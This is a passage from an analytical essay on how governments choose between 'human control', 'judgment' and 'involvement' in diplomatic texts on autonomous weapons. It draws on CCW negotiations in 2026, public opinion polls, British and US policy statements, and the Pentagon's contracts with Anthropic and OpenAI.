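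The positions of Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are harder to interpret. As EU members they stand behind a statement that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" must be retained, but as sponsors of the draft articles they back a text that does not require it. In September, Czechia explained its position by treating control as a means of complying with the law, which is one way to reconcile the two. Governments may also let a common EU statement pass because the phrase matters more to their partners than to them. The Baltic states and Poland did not take part in the September debate on these paragraphs, so their own preference is difficult to judge.

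Endorsing an open declaration commits a government to even less. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsers of the summit text, including all eleven sponsors of the European paper and six of the eleven sponsors of the draft articles. Austria, Pakistan and Panama also endorsed it, although the text does not call for human control, which Panama's delegate in Geneva described as central to the talks. These governments probably saw no conflict, because the text covers military AI in general and leaves autonomous weapons to the expert group.

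States seem to be more selective about what they sign when a text might become the basis of a treaty. Both drafting groups contain governments that endorsed the summit text, yet no government sponsored both groups' papers. Sponsoring a working paper in Geneva is therefore better evidence of what a state wants than endorsing a declaration, although it may show the state's view of a treaty more clearly than its preferred wording.

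Five sponsors of the draft articles are missing from the Spanish list: the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection against Russia and may have followed the United States, although Ukraine, which has at least as much reason to worry about American support, endorsed the text, as did Romania and Finland. The five may also still endorse it. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed at the time, so at least ten endorsed it later.

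Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea endorsed the text without the United States, so close allies don't always wait for an American signature. The wording doesn't easily explain the American refusal. The text is not binding and refers to human judgement rather than "human control", and the United States had accepted "human judgment and control" at the previous summit. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points instead to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, including the dispute over Greenland.

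## Reassuring voters, legislators and other publics at home

Perhaps governments choose their term for the human role mainly for listeners at home. Few voters hear about the declarations that allies sign, but some hear what ministers say in Parliament. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". In 2022 the Ministry of Defence switched to "involvement".

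### Why a vague pledge is cheap

A minister defending the gun at the air base might say that a human is always in control of it. This pledge lowers opposition because many listeners will imagine someone deciding on each shot, while the minister may mean only that an officer chose the gun's sector and switched it on. The pledge barely constrains the armed forces, because it doesn't name anything the officer must do. If the minister had promised that an operator would approve every shot, a journalist who saw the gun firing in automatic mode could prove the promise false.

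A wish to reassure people at home can explain a government's choice of word only if those people care whether a human decides and a promise can change their minds. If this explanation is right, we would also expect governments to use more reassuring words at home than in Geneva.

An example from 2019 suggests that governments can pledge to retain human control without working to make it law. The polling company YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should "work towards an international ban" on these weapons. All ten governments agreed that it was important to retain human control over the use of force, but none was working for new international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). But by September 2025, at least five of the ten, including Germany and Italy, had said they were ready to negotiate.

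### What people object to

The longest series of polls comes from Ipsos, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid to ask about lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2017, 56 percent of respondents opposed their use. By December 2018, 61 percent did across 26 countries, according to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). When Ipsos repeated the survey two years later with 20,505 adults in 28 countries, 61 percent were again opposed and 21 percent were in favour, according to *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). In Britain, 56 percent were opposed, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*.

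The survey asked about weapons that select and attack targets "without further human intervention", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). Because such weapons involve no human role after activation, the answers can't show whether respondents would rather hear a promise of "control" or of "judgment". The opponents' reasons are more informative. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes, reports that about 66 percent of the opponents thought that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53 percent thought that the weapons would be unaccountable.

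The national figures don't match the positions governments take in Geneva. In the 2018 survey, opposition to autonomous weapons was highest in Türkiye (78 percent) and South Korea (74 percent). Yet both governments oppose a treaty, and South Korea prefers the phrase that separates "human" from "control". The reassurance theory could still hold if Koreans don't follow the Geneva talks, because their government could then say one thing there and another at home.

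In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. People in every country gave the lowest rating to an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. In the other eight countries, people leaned slightly towards accepting it. They would probably have rated an offensive weapon lower.

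The survey also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who strongly objected rated the fully autonomous system lower, but their objections had almost no bearing on their support for the six uses taken together. A promise of human control therefore addresses a real but narrow worry. Most of the variation in support came from how useful people found AI in general and how willing they were to use military force.

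Public opinion at home probably has little to do with China's attachment to the word "control". Jungherr and colleagues found relatively high support for military AI in China. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, also found that Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons. People in China may answer such questions cautiously, but nothing in these results suggests that their government is under pressure to promise more human control.

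### Whether a promise changes minds

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tested how far opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. When he asked Americans about the weapons without giving any background, 48 percent opposed them, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Among respondents who first read a scenario, support reached 61 percent when the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41 percent when the weapons would be used offensively and were no more effective, according to a review of such studies, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

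Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticised Horowitz's design in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She objected that he had suggested possible advantages to respondents but never malfunctions or dead civilians, and that leading questions can produce almost any answer. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that most people know little about the subject, so their opinions depend partly on how politicians and campaigners present it, and he wanted to imitate that process. Carpenter agreed that elites can manipulate opinion on these weapons, as the reassurance theory assumes, but neither of them tested the effect of promising human control.

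*Algorithmic Aversion?* came closer with a June 2022 survey of 999 American adults, who read a story about a United Nations force planning to strike an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot chose the target or one whose software chose it. Only 7 percent of those who read the basic version of the story preferred the autonomous drone.

Some respondents also read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Half of them were also told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no significant difference to their choice. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were, however, about ten times as high when its risk of error was modestly lower than when the risks were equal.

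This is a problem for a government that hopes to reassure people by talking about responsibility. Most people in a separate sample thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but that belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Americans seem to want a person choosing the target largely because they expect a person to make fewer mistakes. If so, a minister could reassure them with good test results as well as a pledge about the human role. Such results may not sway everyone, since Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends partly on moral conviction.

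Preferences may also differ between countries. A 2024 Japanese survey, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

None of these studies asked people to compare "control", "judgment" and "involvement". Several recent American polls allow a rough comparison, because their sponsors happened to use different words. They are:

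- ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a technology think tank;
- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), from a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, with a further result from the same poll in Rocco, in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*;
- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which covers AI in general.

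| Poll | Respondents | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 adults | A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% agree |
| Rocco, March 2026 | about 2,200 people | Decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI | 75% agree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | the same people | The military should have safeguards against AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons "with no human oversight" | 66% yes |
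| AP-NORC, October 2026 | adults | The government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | about 80% |

Requiring a human to always make the final decision is a much stricter standard than requiring "meaningful human judgment", yet the two got nearly the same support. The polls differ in other ways, and the question about safeguards covers surveillance as well as weapons, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of word matters little to the public. But if people can't tell the promises apart, a government that cares only about reassuring them should pick the one that restricts it least. That would fit Britain's choice of "involvement" but wouldn't explain why "control" is popular.

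Governments can also win support without promising anything about the human role. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 percent favoured it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was developing them.

### Britain's move from "control" to "involvement"

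When Astor pledged human control in 2013, no existing machine met the Ministry of Defence's definition of "autonomous". The ministry repeated the pledge, with the same definition, in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. Under that definition, ministers could promise never to field fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything the forces had or expected to buy.

By 2022 the ministry was planning for much more autonomy. That June it published its first AI strategy, together with the policy that introduced "involvement", in which it warned that real-time human supervision could sometimes inappropriately constrain military performance. A pledge that weapons would always be under human control had become harder to keep, at least if listeners took "control" to mean supervision.

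In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems criticised the looseness of the new policy. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It pointed out that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one. It also asked the government to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment. In its reply the following February, the government declined to adopt a definition and kept the word "involvement".

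This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. The audience in 2013, 2022 and 2023 was British, many of them legislators who cared about the subject. Over that period the government replaced "control" with the weaker "involvement", and it did not change back when they complained. Public opinion had not obviously become more relaxed, although nobody seems to have tested whether Britons found "involvement" less reassuring than "control".

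The word "control" returned in a different setting on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention weapons. Burnham was worried about AI that could improve itself without human direction, and he wanted an international agreement on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

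Burnham did not apply that guardrail to weapons. If he had, it would rule out an anti-radar munition that nobody can contact after launch. His promise would mostly burden AI companies, not the armed forces. Nine days before he made it, states meeting in Geneva had agreed to start work on an instrument on autonomous weapons, so campaigners can now quote a prime minister to British negotiators.

### "Human control" over nuclear weapons

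In Geneva, American officials have rejected "human control" for autonomous weapons, but they have promised it for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That summer, the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain "human control and involvement" for such actions.

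The State Department put almost the same sentence in the first version of the Political Declaration in February 2023, then removed it before November. It may have done so because most of the countries it hoped would endorse the text have no nuclear weapons. American voters are unlikely to be the reason, since they had as much cause to want the promise in November as in February.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had about two months left in office and faced no further election. The statement mattered mainly because the Chinese government joined it.

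Members of Congress have been just as willing to use strong words about nuclear weapons. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed banning federal spending on nuclear launches by any autonomous weapon not subject to "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use. The bill did not pass, but the defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other autonomous weapons, the Senate Armed Services Committee kept to "judgment" in 2026, though legislators were answering to the same voters.

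The nuclear promise is easy to make because it describes what the United States already does. A president would have minutes to decide, and no American commander is asking for software that could launch a nuclear missile by itself, whereas ships' crews already rely on software that fires weapons.

The nuclear promise by Biden and Xi also refers to control over the decision to use a weapon, not over the weapon in operation. Nobody can call back an intercontinental missile after launch, so it would fail the strict test of control that Human Rights Watch applies to autonomous weapons. But the American delegation in Geneva would say that a president who alone decides whether to launch it has exercised judgment.

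### The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 brought the issue of human control over weapons to a much wider American public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Anthropic kept to its two conditions, no fully autonomous weapons and no mass domestic surveillance. The Lieber Institute post on American policy reports that the Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

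In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI models were not reliable enough to power weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The objection was therefore about error, which is also what moved opinion most in *Algorithmic Aversion?*.

The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, responded publicly that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". "Involvement" is the term Britain uses, and it is a weaker commitment than "judgment", the term in the department's own directive.

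OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". The contract language that OpenAI then published refers instead to "human control". It allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires such control.

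OpenAI's clause keeps its models out of a weapon only if an existing rule requires human control of that weapon. Directive 3000.09 does not require "human control" as a general standard, and it lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without further human action. Suppose they approved a drone swarm that picks its own targets. Anthropic's condition would still have kept its models out of the swarm. OpenAI's clause might not, because a government lawyer could argue that no existing rule requires human control of that swarm.

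OpenAI pointed to other protections. It would provide its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone that has to work without a radio link. It also said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract's limits. That could matter now that the president has ordered an update.

Public opinion favoured the companies that wanted limits. In the ITIF poll, 53 percent of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29 percent thought they must give the military full access. In Change Research's March survey of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. The Pentagon still refused Anthropic's condition. It would say "involvement" to the public and sign a contract containing "human control", but it would not accept a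 limit on what it could build.

### Does the noun follow the audience?

The statements below come from the two governments whose wording has varied most. If these governments chose their term for the human role to suit the audience, their statements to the public and legislators should share a word that is missing from their statements to foreign diplomats.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Subject | Human role |
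|---|---|---|---|
| British defence minister, 2013 | House of Lords | weapons | control |
| British Ministry of Defence, 2022 | British public | autonomous weapons | involvement |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | foreign governments | nuclear weapons | control and involvement |
| President Biden, 2024 | China and the world | nuclear weapons | control |
| Pentagon spokesperson, February 2026 | American public | autonomous weapons | involvement |
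| American delegation, March 2026 | foreign governments | autonomous weapons | judgment and care |
| British delegation, September 2026 | foreign governments | autonomous weapons | control and judgment |
| British prime minister, November 2026 | MPs and public | AI in general | control |

Governments use "control" with both domestic and foreign audiences, and Britain gave foreign diplomats a stronger phrase in 2026 than it had given its own public in 2022. The weapon under discussion predicts the wording better than the audience does. Both governments promised human control of nuclear weapons, which they had no plans to give up, and were more careful when they discussed weapons they might want to operate autonomously. Astor's pledge is only an apparent exception, because it came with a definition that excluded every weapon Britain had.

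Parnell's remark is the best evidence that the audience also affects which words governments choose. Within two weeks, American officials discussing the same class of weapon used "involvement" with the public and "judgment and care" with diplomats. But a spokesperson answering critics on social media may have been less careful than a delegation with lawyers. "Involvement" is also an odd choice for someone trying to be as reassuring as possible, unless the public hears little difference between the words.

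Explaining a government's choice of noun by what it would give up in making the promise can become circular, if the only evidence that it would give something up is that it avoids the promise. Britain and the United States offer some separate evidence. The British defence ministry had stated in 2022 that supervision could limit weapons' performance, and American presidents kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves long before anyone asked them to promise to do so.

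## How the words are traded in negotiations that need consensus

A government can choose its own words in a speech or a policy paper, but the 128 parties to the CCW must agree on one wording. They adopt a text only if none of them formally objects, so a delegation that dislikes a word can demand something in return for accepting it. In 2026 delegations bargained like this for months over where to put the word "human", and then for a week over whether to "negotiate".

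### What one objector can do

Suppose 0 stands for no agreed text and 10 for a strict treaty, and a state accepts any text closer to its preference than 0 is. A state that prefers 8 will accept anything on the scale, while a state that prefers 1 will accept nothing above 2. If 127 states prefer 8 and one prefers 1, the text can't go above 2, and winning over more undecided states makes no difference.

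Supporters of strict rules can also block consensus, and Egypt hinted that it might. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, its delegate said it would be better to admit that more work was needed than to adopt language "emptied of the substance". But a state that wants strict rules still gains more from weak rules than from none, so few delegations will have expected Egypt to block the text.

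A more serious threat is to leave the talks. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and concluded their own treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. An objector that wants to avoid such a treaty may accept more than 2 to keep the talks in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the committee preparing the review conference that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive", so it evidently sees some value in keeping the subject where it has a veto.

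The model represents a text as one number, but a real text has many parts. A delegation can accept a word it dislikes in one paragraph because it got the wording it wanted in another. The expert group's chair tried to settle the dispute over the human role through such trades.

### From December to March

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS said it had "provisionally found consensus" on this phrase, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Any delegation could therefore reopen the phrase until the last evening.

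The phrase also mattered more than it had a year earlier. That December the UN General Assembly called on CCW states to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", so wording that delegations accepted now might end up in a treaty. Still, Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, found "cautious optimism" when the chair briefed observers in January on his latest changes.

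In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute post by Mako and Al-Thani, the delegation argued that this wording better reflected the flexible standard in Pentagon policy and still satisfied IHL. For the officer at the air base, the American phrase would have covered the decision to switch on the gun and the care taken in making it, but it would not have required any control over the gun afterwards.

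Part of the phrase's appeal was that it drew on "agreed language", meaning words that the group had adopted before. Diplomats give such words special weight because a delegation that rejects them has to explain why it once accepted them. The words "good faith" came from the expert group's 2019 report, while no report had ever endorsed "human control". But every earlier report had needed American consent, so the agreed language included only words that the United States had been willing to accept.

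The March proposal failed, and by September the United States had also changed its position. It was ready to accept the word "control" as long as "human" did not come directly before it.

### The chair's package

The draft final report of July said "human judgement and control". In August the chair circulated suggestions that reversed the phrase to "control and human judgement", and the group debated them formally on 1 September. The chair told delegates that the changes to this paragraph were a "package deal", in which a new second sentence made up for the reversal in the first. The new sentence said that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL.

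Other changes favoured one side or the other. Governments wary of new duties got rid of the limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself. Supporters of firm rules gained a reference to international law as a whole. They also got a broader rule against weapons changing their own mission parameters, which had previously applied only "while active in an operational context".

The sentence calling for "context-appropriate" judgment and control lost that qualifier with hardly any argument. The United States and Stop Killer Robots were both content with the change, for opposite reasons. The American delegation had long had concerns about the phrase and preferred to list the factors that people should consider. The campaigners thought that the level of control should always be the same, "which is to say sufficient", and that only the measures used to achieve it should vary.

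The chair also dropped the statement that control need not be constant and direct, and several delegations asked the chair to restore it. Türkiye wanted the statement to limit what the text could require. Norway valued it because it made "human control" easier for sceptical governments to accept.

A package is meant to stop delegations from keeping the parts they like and reopening the rest. This one partly worked. Italy, Spain and Bulgaria said they could accept the reversal, but only together with the second sentence. But the United States, Israel and Russia welcomed or accepted the reversal and then asked to rewrite the second sentence.

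### What the reversal meant to each side

Israel objected to the old order because of how people would read it. Its delegate conceded that "human judgment and control" need not imply ongoing control over a weapon, but said the wording "strongly invites" that reading, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

The American and British arguments were about what control consists of. The American delegate said armed forces had for decades built "automated measures of control" into weapons to give effect to human judgments about the law. Portugal had warned that the new order could allow control without a human in the loop, and the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance with IHL may require.

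Pakistan's delegate did not think there was any kind of control other than human control. People limit where and for how long a weapon operates, set its target profile and keep the ability to deactivate it, he said, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". If the text put "human" before "judgment" but not before "control", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself.

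The two sides could agree on the facts about a gun and still describe it differently. If its software prevents it from firing outside a set sector, a British official might call the software a control, while a Pakistani official might say that the officer who set the sector controls the gun through it. They would disagree more seriously about a gun whose software chose its own sector in response to the drones it detected. Under the new word order, a government could count that software as "control", while the old order required the control to be human.

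Norway and the United States also measured the concession from different starting points. Norway saw the old phrase as already a major concession, while the United States saw it as a demand the group had never accepted. Each could sincerely believe it had given up more than the other, so a compromise halfway between the latest two drafts looked unfair to both.

### A sentence that satisfied neither side

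The second sentence was meant to reassure supporters of control, but they found it too weak, while other critics found it too strong. Pakistan objected to the word "provided", and Pakistan and Norway both feared that a single determination before activation could substitute for control.

The United States and Russia objected to requiring the determination at all, and Israel thought it contradicted the idea of indirect control. Sri Lanka objected to the word "indirectly", which it regarded as a loophole for replacing supervision with programming.

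The table compares the main proposals for the end of the sentence, and what each would have asked of the officer with the gun.

| Proposed by | What follows "directly or indirectly" | What the officer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | people determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL | reach a conclusion before switching on |
| New Zealand | people determine that the use "will be carried out in compliance" | reach a conclusion about how the gun will actually be used |
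| Israel | the use will comply with IHL | ensure a lawful result, with no set way of deciding |
| Russia | "in accordance with applicable IHL" | follow existing law |
| United States | people judge what the rules require and give effect to that judgment through control | judge in good faith and act on the judgment |
| Ireland | people keep the necessary judgment and the capacity to give effect to it throughout the operation | stay able to act on a new judgment while the gun is running |

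The American and Irish versions are closer than the two countries' views of a treaty would suggest. Both separate the judgment from the control that carries it out, and neither makes the whole duty depend on one finding. They differ mainly on timing. The American version lets the officer carry out a judgment entirely through settings made beforehand, which the Irish version would not always allow.

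### Ireland names its price

Ireland's delegate accepted "control and human judgment" as a basis for his text and did not ask to restore the earlier word order. He did restore the statement that control need not be constant and direct, and he replaced the chair's proviso with the duty to keep judgment and capacity.

In return for the reversal, he wanted the text to require that people retain the capacity to act on their judgment, a standard he said states already met in practice. He also wanted it to limit how long one judgment could cover a weapon's operation, partly by restoring the limit on the number of attacks, and to keep the list of measures mandatory. He argued that if delegations accepted the new order and also turned the measures into examples, the text would only restate IHL.

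Several delegations preferred the old order but were willing to trade on these terms. Mexico accepted the new phrase as long as Ireland's paragraph came with it. Belgium also wanted a stronger paragraph and a mandatory list in exchange. Norway wanted to add its requirement to reassess when circumstances changed.

Among the opponents, Israel had "serious concerns" about the language. South Korea said it needed more time to understand new concepts such as retaining a capacity, although only three days remained. Germany supported most of the proposal but, like Singapore and Finland, did not support the words "throughout the operation of the system".

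The American delegate returned to the subject that afternoon with a counteroffer. He said his proposed measure for stopping an attack "to the extent feasible" would address the worry about long gaps between a human judgment and its effects. He traced the qualifier to the group's 2019 report. His offer would have moved Ireland's concern from the paragraph that defined the human role to the list of measures.

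### "Should", "can" and sentences without either

Negotiators bargained just as intensely over verbs, because the verb determines whether a measure is a duty. In the December draft, states "should ensure" judgment and control through a list of measures. The chair's new version avoided words like "must" and "should" and stated that the measures "include, inter alia" the items on the list.

Egypt complained that the wording lacked both a duty and someone to fulfil it, and asked for "shall" or "should ensure", with states as the subject. Israel asked for "can include, where appropriate". India preferred a formula from the group's 2023 report, under which states should take such measures "where necessary". Austria, supported by Ireland, New Zealand and Pakistan, wanted the text to say that judgment and control "requires" a range of factors, rather than "entails" them.

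Norway thought the chair's solution "quite clever", because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted them mandatory but could accept the chair's version, since "if we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either". Leaving out the verb let both sides keep their views. It also left the officer's lawyers without a clear answer on whether the gun needed a time limit.

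At six that evening the chair told delegates that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs. He planned to return to them the following evening in informal consultations, which the public transcripts do not cover. The transcripts therefore include most of the arguments about the phrase but not the bargaining that settled it.

### The report of 4 September

Delegates had a revised draft when they met on 3 September, and India said the group had reached "some provisional understanding" on the human role. The paragraphs on that subject, 35 to 38 in the July draft, were now 34 to 36. Pakistan still wanted work on paragraph 35. Norway's delegate called the draft "a razor-thin landing zone" and warned that his country would find it hard to support anything weaker, according to the United Nations transcript.

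The renumbering resulted partly from the deletion of the old paragraph 34. Under that paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Cuba said most delegations had supported it. Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted its loss, though the Philippines accepted the reasons. The bans on using such weapons remained. The deletion may matter more to civilians than the order of two nouns, but delegates debated it far less in the formal sessions.

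Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Late deletions are hard to resist under consensus because a delegation that wants a paragraph back has to reopen a text that others have just accepted, with hours left before the mandate expires. New Zealand made much the same point when it said that the late hour called for restraint and flexibility from everyone.

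On the last day the chair suspended the formal meeting and asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past midnight without missing its deadline. The report is therefore dated Friday 4 September, while The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reports that 128 countries agreed on Saturday.

The adopted report refers to "control and human judgment". Presenting it to the preparatory committee the following week, the chair said that the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and that they specify how people exercise both. This is his description, not the wording of the paragraph, but it shows how two of the disputes ended. The word "human" comes directly before "judgment" but not before "control". The reference to the law is narrower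 than in the chair's August version but broader than IHL alone. It closely follows a compromise that the American delegation had proposed, taken from the CCW's preamble.

In a statement for the record a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs in which the text used "must", according to the United Nations transcript. The list included paragraph 34, on using the weapons lawfully, and paragraph 37, on legal reviews, but not paragraphs 35 and 36. Although Türkiye said that its list was incomplete, the omission fits the chair's plan to describe control, judgment and the measures without verbs of obligation.

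The group also recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work would continue. It did not mention negotiations in either recommendation.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The governments that had accepted the September report wanted different things from it. Austria told the preparatory committee that the elements should now be the basis for a negotiating mandate, and that more deliberation would solve nothing. Russia hoped that the expert group would "remain a forum for discussions". On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting.

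Russia blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute was over the rights of observers. Delegations then turned to a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported. Løvold, who is critical of both Russia and the United States, followed the proposal during the week.

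| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | the same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
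| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Square brackets mark words that delegations have not agreed on, and any delegation can mark a paragraph as unsettled by asking for brackets around it. By Thursday, brackets surrounded all the operative parts of the proposal. The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols on particular weapons.

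Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text. The second objection is odd because the CCW's full title is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks ended just before five in the morning with a mandate for an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

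Supporters of a treaty may have lost less than it seemed when they gave up "negotiate". In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But the cybercrime mandate named a convention. In Geneva, treaty supporters had given up the word "protocol" before anyone replaced the verb, and without "protocol" the mandate did not commit states to a treaty, whichever verb it used.

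The words "by consensus" probably matter most, because they let any party keep its veto in the next stage, when the parties will have to agree on what the instrument says and whether it is binding.

### Delay or conviction

Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, a process that commits them to nothing. On this view, the disputes over words were meant to use up time. Alternatively, the objectors may have had a legal position and defended it sentence by sentence, as delegations are supposed to do. The evidence differs between the two governments, and between September and November.

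In September the United States behaved much like a government with a real legal concern. It had made the same legal argument since at least March 2025, and it had reason to care about the exact words because agreeing to them could create evidence of customary law. It offered replacement text for nearly every sentence it disliked, in one place asked for stronger wording than the chair's, and joined the consensus once the text had changed enough.

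None of this proves that the United States wanted the talks to succeed. A government trying to prevent a treaty could also submit careful amendments, and the United States had a second reason to weaken the text because it opposed binding rules. But a delegation that only wanted delay could have objected on the last night of the September session, causing it to fail and leaving the review conference without any agreed elements.

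Russia acted similarly in September. It could accept either order of the nouns and proposed a shorter version of the second sentence. It objected to the original sentence on the grounds that nobody could say who would judge whether a forecast had been correct, which was a reasonable legal question.

Russia's actions in November are harder to explain as a defence of the law. Negotiating creates no duty to join the resulting treaty, and the 2:00 text already required consensus, so Russia could have taken part and blocked any rule it disliked. Refusing the word "negotiate" gave it no additional legal protection. The opening-day dispute over observers had nothing to do with the law on weapons either. When supporters of a treaty removed a binding protocol from the text, Russia then objected to what remained.

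Russia's motive may still be sincere. It has said for years that existing law is sufficient, and a government that believes this has no reason to agree to negotiate new rules. Løvold also reports, from conversations in the corridors, that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, the diplomats may have had no choice, but their government had decided in advance to reject any wording that included "negotiate". Euronews described the effect during the talks in the headline *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

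The evidence about the United States in November is thinner. Press reports name it among the governments resisting a binding mandate, and Løvold writes that it and Russia gradually weakened the text together. But the specific objections he reports from the last night all came from Russia. A government that expects another to block a text can stay quiet and avoid the blame, so its silence is weak evidence of what it would have accepted.

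Supporters of "human control" may have conceded too much in September because they expected another chance. Norway said that future work would have to "debug" and improve the text. Denmark was content to adjust finer points later, and Chile called the report a starting point. Under the November mandate, putting "human" back in front of "control" will require the consent of the United States and Israel, which asked for the word to be moved.

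## Deliberate ambiguity in arms control texts

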